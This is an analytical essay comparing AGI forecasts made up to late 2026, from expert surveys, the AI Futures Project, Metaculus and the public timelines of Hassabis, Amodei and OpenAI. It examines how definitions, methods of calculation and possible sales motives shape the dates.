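These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In the single year since the previous survey, the HLMI forecast had moved 13 years earlier, from 2060, and the FAOL forecast 48 years earlier, from 2164. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, but its respondents answered before reasoning models existed and almost three years before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of later forecasts and found that AI experts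 had again expected progress to be slower than it was, although they did better than superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

### From automated coding to top-expert AI

The AI Futures Project offers a cleaner comparison because its forecasters date several milestones at once, using the same evidence and definitions written to fit together. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts, including Brendan Halstead's first. The table shows when each forecaster thought the chance of an Automated Coder would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent.

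| Forecaster | 10% | 50% (median) | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was November 2028, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's website. Changing the target from software engineering to nearly everything a mind can do therefore moved his forecast by 12 months. The gap is small because he believes in a fast feedback loop. Lifland's gap was wider, at about three years. In January 2026 his medians were early 2032 for the Automated Coder and the start of 2035 for TED-AI.

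Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts differ even more by target. In spring 2026, he predicted in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that by the end of that year AI would have even odds of completing software projects that take a person years or decades, as long as the results were cheap and easy to check and the work needed little originality. Yet he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent, up from about 15. Someone who defined AGI as the first achievement would therefore expect it at least two years earlier than someone who defined it as the second.

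The rule about nested definitions can also expose mistakes. The reader who quoted Kokotajlo's TED-AI date noticed that his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was December 2028, a month after the TED-AI date. An AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks should be able to do AI research, so the order looks wrong. The most likely cause is that he adjusted only one of the dates by hand. In their August post, the forecasters gave their own final dates for the Automated Coder, TED-AI and superintelligence, but not for the Superhuman AI Researcher. A month is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, but a larger reversal would be a reason to distrust both.

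A forecast's "median" can mean more than one thing. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the median of many simulations from the result of a single run with every input at its median value. Both differ from a forecaster's all-things-considered median, which allows for things the model leaves out. A reader found two dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher on the project's website, June and November 2028, both based on Kokotajlo's inputs and the same method. They probably differ because one comes from a single run and the other from many simulations. The five-month difference is almost half the gap between Kokotajlo's Automated Coder and TED-AI medians.

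All of the August forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project admits that this had not been clear before. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasters had allowed for delays such as government intervention, but some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. If governments paused AI development from 2027 to 2032, a forecast that simply said "2027" would be wrong, but Kokotajlo's forecast of an Automated Coder in November 2027 would not be refuted, because he had not predicted what would happen in a pause.

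### Forecasts with published test conditions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two long-running questions about AGI. Both specify what a single system has to do and require it to be general enough to discuss its own work, so that a developer can't bundle separate programs together.

| Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, using text, images and sound |
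| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | Average at least 90% on a broad set of academic questions, with at least 75% in each subject |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, with suitable robot hardware |

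*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the median forecast was February 2028 for the weaker question and July 2033 for the stronger one. Many of the same people answer both questions, so most of the gap of almost five and a half years must come from the difference in conditions. The main reason is probably that the stronger question requires a robot to assemble a model car by following a manual. AI had already done very well on exam questions and short programming problems, but fitting small parts together takes dexterity that no language model can supply by itself.

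Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's site gave the Metaculus median for AGI on 4 September 2026 as February 2033. If this was the stronger question, as the date suggests, the median had moved by only five months since February, while Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved by about eight months between spring and August. The stronger question depends on robotic dexterity, so a summer of rapid progress in coding and mathematics would do little to change its forecast.

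The weaker question's conditions look modest for current models, but the Loebner Prize no longer takes place, and someone has to show that one system meets all four conditions. Forecasters may therefore be predicting partly when someone will run the tests. Meeting the stronger question's conditions also doesn't guarantee meeting the weaker one's, since a system could build the car and still fail to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*.

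Fixed conditions at least allow a fair comparison of forecasts over time. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on thresholds like these have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the conditions include robotics. The questions did not get easier in that time, so the drop reflects a change in what forecasters believe about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids the word "AGI" and asks for probabilities instead of a date. It surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month. Early questions described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the fastest, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops cancer cures by itself. In results published in November 2025, the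 average expert gave this scenario a 23 per cent chance and gave a 28 per cent chance to the slowest, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society.

The fastest scenario is close to Amodei's Nobel-level criterion, and the 23 per cent figure is one of the few broad expert estimates for anything like it. But the figure is hard to convert into a forecast of AGI, because the scenario combines several achievements that may come years apart. Panellists also had to choose the scenario that fitted best, so an expert could pick the fastest one while expecting AI to write only mediocre novels. The estimate also predates the mathematical results of 2026.

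### When everyone uses the same definition

Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same definition, model and data for their August forecasts of the Automated Coder, and could talk to one another freely, yet their medians spanned 26 months. That is more than twice the gap between Kokotajlo's own medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI. These forecasts are strong evidence against the claim in *Futures of Intelligence* that the large differences between AGI forecasts come "almost entirely" from confusing different levels of ability, and not from real disagreement about the pace of progress.

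The medians also leave out most of the disagreement. The three forecasters' dates for a 10 per cent chance of an Automated Coder were within five months of one another, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for a 90 per cent chance were 40 years apart. Lifland thought it quite possible that something would hold AI back for decades, while Kokotajlo largely did not.

None of the reasons Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave for their forecasts concerns the meaning of "Automated Coder". Kokotajlo stayed close to the model because three extrapolations, based on coding uplift, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, gave nearly the same date. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's previous model, which predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, and he thinks his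 later date of 2030 now looks more accurate. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all of them. He says he guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, but someone who expects fast progress may guess high each time. Readers of the post also doubted the revenue method, because a company can sell more AI without getting closer to replacing its programmers.

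Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But it notes that two people can predict the same scores and still disagree about HLMI if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the staff of Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI.

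METR's report on Anthropic brought the AI Futures forecasters closer together. Lifland and colleagues all then predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speedup from AI by November as large as METR's figures implied had been less than 4 per cent. The forecasters now put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Kokotajlo's figure had been 23 per cent in August, according to the same reader's comment.

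Even with the same definition and mostly the same evidence, the same forecasters could get dates more than a year apart by changing the method of calculation. Their model gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. A straight-line projection of AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty in the inputs, and an exponential projection of the speedups that staff reported gave mid-2028.

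Others who saw the METR report changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, which implies a median in 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes both the evidence and the connection between the milestones. He thinks Anthropic's acceleration owes about as much to extra chips for experiments as to help from AI. He once assumed that AI made the company's researchers seven times faster, but now finds this implausible. By his calculation, a speedup that large would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models. He also notes that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, which would be surprising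 if better internal models gave those rivals a decisive lead.

His other objection concerns the step from the Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. People who expect AGI to take a long time often think this step needs data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its findings should not change their minds. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but has not examined it closely. If it exists, the METR report could justify an earlier date for the research-automation criterion while leaving the dates for broader definitions almost unchanged. The choice of definition would then matter far more than Kokotajlo's 12-month gap suggests.

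### The forecasts side by side

Company leaders' own dates are not in this table, because they seldom come with a stated probability.

| Definition | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | late 2023 | 2047 |
| FAOL | AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | late 2023 | 2116 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | Metaculus users | February 2026 | February 2028 |
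| Metaculus, stronger question | Metaculus users | February 2026 | July 2033 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder | Halstead | August 2026 | January 2029 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | August 2026 | January 2030 |
| TED-AI | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | November 2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | December 2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland | November 2026 | 2027 |
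| Superhuman AI Researcher | Mowshowitz | November 2026 | 2028 (implied) |

An average of these rows would not be meaningful because they concern different events, the AI Futures dates assume that nothing slows development down, and Metaculus counts a system only once its developer has announced it. A company that kept its system secret for a year would delay the Metaculus date by a year without affecting the others.

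When a forecast was made can matter as much as the definition it uses. A system that can do all AI research can also write the code for it, so anyone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 must also expect an Automated Coder by then. In the 12 weeks between his August and November forecasts, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder must therefore have moved at least two years earlier, from January 2030 to the end of 2027 or before, even though the definition stayed the same.

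## The dates Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI have given, and how they have fared

Hassabis and Amodei have each forecast AGI, as each defines it, often enough to show how their expectations have changed. OpenAI has mostly set targets for automating research. The table converts these forecasts and targets into calendar dates.

| Date of statement | Who | Statement | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (Paris) | Amodei | A Nobel-level model in 2026 or 2027 | 2026–2027 |
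| 2025 (Paris) | Hassabis | 50% chance by the end of the decade | Median of late 2030 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Perhaps one to two years away | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | "five to 10 years away" | 2031–2036 |
| February 2026 | Amodei | 50% chance within two, maybe three years | Median of early 2028 or early 2029 |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | Very good chance within five years | By spring 2031 |
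| June 2026 | Hassabis | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | March 2028 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The Paris forecasts given here are from Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, who restated them at Davos in January 2026. Neither man corrected her. Hassabis said he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, but later gave five to ten years. These statements don't fit together well, because a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2030 puts half the probability in a period that "five to 10 years" leaves out.

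His dates then moved closer. In April he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck, according to The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026). He gave the June date in a talk at Stanford, according to Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. Kanchwala quotes him as telling the Wall Street Journal's magazine by October, "I'm updating nearer and nearer". He had moved by just over a year and a half if he started the year at the end of 2030, or by more than four years if he started in the middle of the five-to-ten-year range.

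Amodei's dates have slipped slightly. At Davos he said his Paris forecast would not be "that far off". A month later, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a "50/50" hunch that powerful AI was one to two years away, maybe one to three, and put the chance of it within ten years at 90 per cent.

These figures fit a model in which powerful AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. A 50 per cent chance within three years implies about 21 per cent a year, and 90 per cent within ten years. On this model, the chance by the end of 2027 was only about 35 per cent, or 48 per cent if he meant two years instead of three. If 2027 passes without powerful AI, that will refute what he said in Paris but count only weakly against what he told Patel.

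The February figures seem to be Amodei's most recent forecast that includes a probability. In September he argued for slowing down to gain "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He evidently thought models had not yet reached that level, but the remark includes no date for when they would.

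In November, Amodei predicted in a video for investors that AI would eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*. His 2024 essay allowed five to ten years between powerful AI and the defeat of most diseases. To meet the new deadline, powerful AI would have to arrive by 2031 if the work takes five years, or exist already if it takes ten. The prediction is compatible with his earlier dates for powerful AI but doesn't commit him to them.

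### Definition or belief

Amodei's target sets a higher level of ability than Hassabis's, but Hassabis's covers more abilities, so it isn't obvious which is easier to reach. Amodei's earlier date could mean that he expects faster progress, or that his target is easier because the last few abilities will take longer to arrive than the rise from ordinary to Nobel-level skill. To tell which, one would have to ask each man when he expects the other's target to be met.

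At Davos, Amodei said that AI might be "better than humans at everything" in one to two years, maybe a little longer, which is nearly the same as his date for powerful AI. Patel asked him when AI could do the job of a video editor who spends months learning an audience's tastes. That job needs continual learning, which Hassabis thinks AI still lacks. Amodei guessed one to three years.

Amodei thinks powerful AI may not need continual learning, because a model can take in as much text during one task as a person reads in days or weeks. He also saw a good chance that researchers would solve continual learning within a year or two. Widening his definition from "most relevant fields" to "everything" therefore barely changes his date.

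Amodei's February median does not cover robotics, which Hassabis counts as part of AGI. Amodei expects the same models to transform robotics, but told Patel to "tack on another year or two" for it. Adding that to his median gives a date between early 2029 and early 2031. Hassabis's date of late 2030 falls within that range, so on this reading the two men hardly disagreed about the technology.

That probably gives the definitions too much weight. Amodei was allowing time for an industry to adopt better robots, and the first system able to control them would come sooner. Most of Hassabis's reasons for caution at Davos concerned natural science and apply equally to Nobel-level research. Amodei himself attributed the difference to how fast AI takes over coding. Different beliefs probably explain most of the gap of about two to three years between their medians.

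By October the gap between Hassabis's and Amodei's forecasts had nearly closed. Hassabis's new range began in late 2028, slightly before the later of Amodei's two medians. Neither man had changed his definition, so their beliefs must have changed, and Hassabis's changed more. His list of missing abilities had shrunk during the year, and AI had made great progress in mathematics.

Hassabis's definition of AGI requires the creativity of the greatest scientists, so he must now expect Nobel-level intelligence by 2028 or 2029 too, though not necessarily the millions of fast copies that Amodei also requires. Amodei's dates have slipped by about a year since Paris. A forecast of "one to two years" can never be proved wrong if the forecaster renews it every year, so it is fairer to judge Amodei by the calendar years he first named.

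### Amodei's forecast in December 2026

Amodei's definition lists six properties, and his forecast requires one AI system to have all of them.

| Property | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Met for set problems in mathematics, but not shown in biology or writing |
| Uses every channel a remote worker has, with more skill than the most capable people | Models have the channels but not the skill. GPT-6 Astra failed more than half of one set of office workflows |
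| Finishes tasks of hours, days or weeks alone | OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October |
| Controls existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment | Met in simple cases, such as the chemistry system Coscientist |
| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Unknown, because companies do not publish the figures |
| Copies work separately or together | Met on a small scale by the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem |

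The first half of Amodei's forecast therefore almost certainly did not come true by the end of 2026. The millions of copies aren't overdue, because he based that number on the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. He also gave Patel a simpler test. If the country of geniuses existed, he said, "Everyone in Washington would know it." It has not arrived by that test either.

Amodei has also made shorter-term predictions about coding. He told Patel that in 2025 he had expected AI to write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and that this had happened at Anthropic and some other places. He called the share of code written by AI a very weak criterion, because software engineers also test programs, set up computers and write memos.

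At Davos he predicted that within six to 12 months AI might do "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work from end to end. That period ends in January 2027. "Most" is arguable, but "all" looks wrong, since OpenAI's agents were still failing three-quarters of one kind of coding task in October. By February he had loosened the forecast to one or two years for end-to-end coding.

However, the process he expects to lead to powerful AI may be moving faster than he estimated. In February he told Patel that coding models sped up progress by perhaps 15 to 20 per cent, up from 5 per cent six months earlier. METR's findings at Anthropic later in the year implied that AI was speeding up progress by about 70 per cent. The two figures come from different methods, and METR's is an average going back to October 2025, so part of the difference may not be real.

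Amodei's deadline of the end of 2027 looks difficult but possible to meet, and agents will have to become much more reliable first. OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks rose from 13 per cent in March 2026 to 35 per cent in October, a 3.6-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds keep growing at that rate, agents will finish 80 per cent of such tasks by about September 2027 and 90 per cent by early 2028. This extrapolation uses only two data points, and Amodei's forecast also requires agents to complete tasks that last for days or weeks.

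Biology may be harder to speed up. A system that starts work in January 2027 will have time for only about three rounds of three-month mouse experiments before December. To make a major discovery by then, it would have to choose the right experiments almost immediately or find something important in existing data. It would also have to meet Amodei's standards for writing and ordinary computer work.

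### OpenAI's targets

OpenAI's dates are for automating AI research, not for meeting the economic criterion in its charter. The company said in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern on schedule, and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These dates are targets for its own work rather than forecasts. OpenAI also wrote the loose definition of the intern and judged for itself whether it had met that definition. Its success is therefore little evidence of how well it can predict AI progress.

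OpenAI's leaders have been vaguer about AGI itself. According to Business Chief, Altman claimed in 2025 that the company had the tools to build AGI and that AI agents could begin joining the workforce. When Astra came out in September 2026, he and his colleagues still disagreed about whether they had reached AGI.

The 2028 target is more demanding, but it seems cautious compared with outside forecasts. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would not even need supervision, during 2027. If the trend in task success continues, agents would reach 90 per cent on day-long tasks only shortly before March 2028, which is later than their forecast. Agents would also have to get much better at planning research.

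### What the last 18 months did to forecasts

No one can score the AGI dates until they come due, but many smaller predictions already have. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his own forecasts and other people's against 18 months of progress. These were some of the largest misses:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
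| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

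Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most forecasters, but he expected AI to reach 97 per cent in 2030, more than three years later than it did. He says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought AI might be much worse at finding new ideas than at solving hard problems with known answers, and gave it only a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027.

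The METR result conflicts with Huxiu's figure for Astra. If AI could already complete three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time in April, a stronger model should not have dropped to 70 minutes in September. Huxiu's figure is either wrong or from a different test, so Astra may be more reliable on short tasks than that figure suggested.

The breakthrough in mathematics surprised others too. In late 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough, in July 2025, and Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

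Forecasters did better on some questions. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. Most of Todd's forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet. The errors were mostly about what AI could do and how much companies could sell, and forecasters could be too cautious about both but still be right about the wider economy.

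Company leaders erred slightly in the other direction. Todd suggests that allowing six to 18 months for what they said would happen in six would have worked well. It is unclear how to apply this rule to AGI. If it means adding up to a year, Amodei's January forecast of one to two years becomes early 2027 to early 2029. If it means multiplying by up to three, the range extends to early 2032. Hassabis's October range would end in 2030 under the first reading and 2035 under the second.

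Todd's verdict is also about leaders as a group. Elon Musk, the CEO of SpaceX, said in December 2025 that he thought "we'll hit AGI in 2026", according to Business Chief. His prediction has come true only under loose definitions of AGI.

### Whether leaders gain from short dates

Investors will pay more for a company that seems close to building AGI, so its leaders have a reason to give early dates. Amodei's prediction about cancer and Alzheimer's came about a week before Anthropic's shares began trading. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) shows him at the opening-bell ceremony on 19 November. In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that it was "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting one's own investments.

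The dates also fit this suspicion. Anthropic needed outside money, and Amodei gave earlier dates than Hassabis, whose work Google could pay for from its profits. But Google also competes for customers and researchers, and Hassabis gave later dates for a long time before bringing them forward.

Amodei's spending is better evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing tenfold in each of the previous two years. Amodei told Patel that the company would go bankrupt if he bought $1 trillion a year of computing, expecting this growth to continue through 2027, and revenue reached only $800 billion.

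Patel thought this caution better suited someone who believed trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei answered that revenue could lag behind powerful AI by one to five years, because drugs need trials and large companies take time to adopt software. His explanation is reasonable, but it means his spending can't confirm his dates. According to Todd, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached around $65 billion by September, slightly ahead of the tenfold pace Amodei had described.

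Amodei's calls for a slowdown are also evidence against the sales motive, since a salesman would not usually ask regulators to delay his product. In September he described AI's exponential growth as a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. At Davos he had said he wished Hassabis's longer timeline were right. But a warning about a product's power can also advertise it, and Anthropic has sped up in the meantime, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Amodei's reason for not slowing down alone is that rivals, especially in China, would continue.

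Forecasts from people with less to gain offer another check for bias. In late 2025, the vast majority of the expert panel's forecasts fell far short of the company leaders' warnings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that when the panel's organisers asked again in spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. They had moved towards the leaders' views before AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem.
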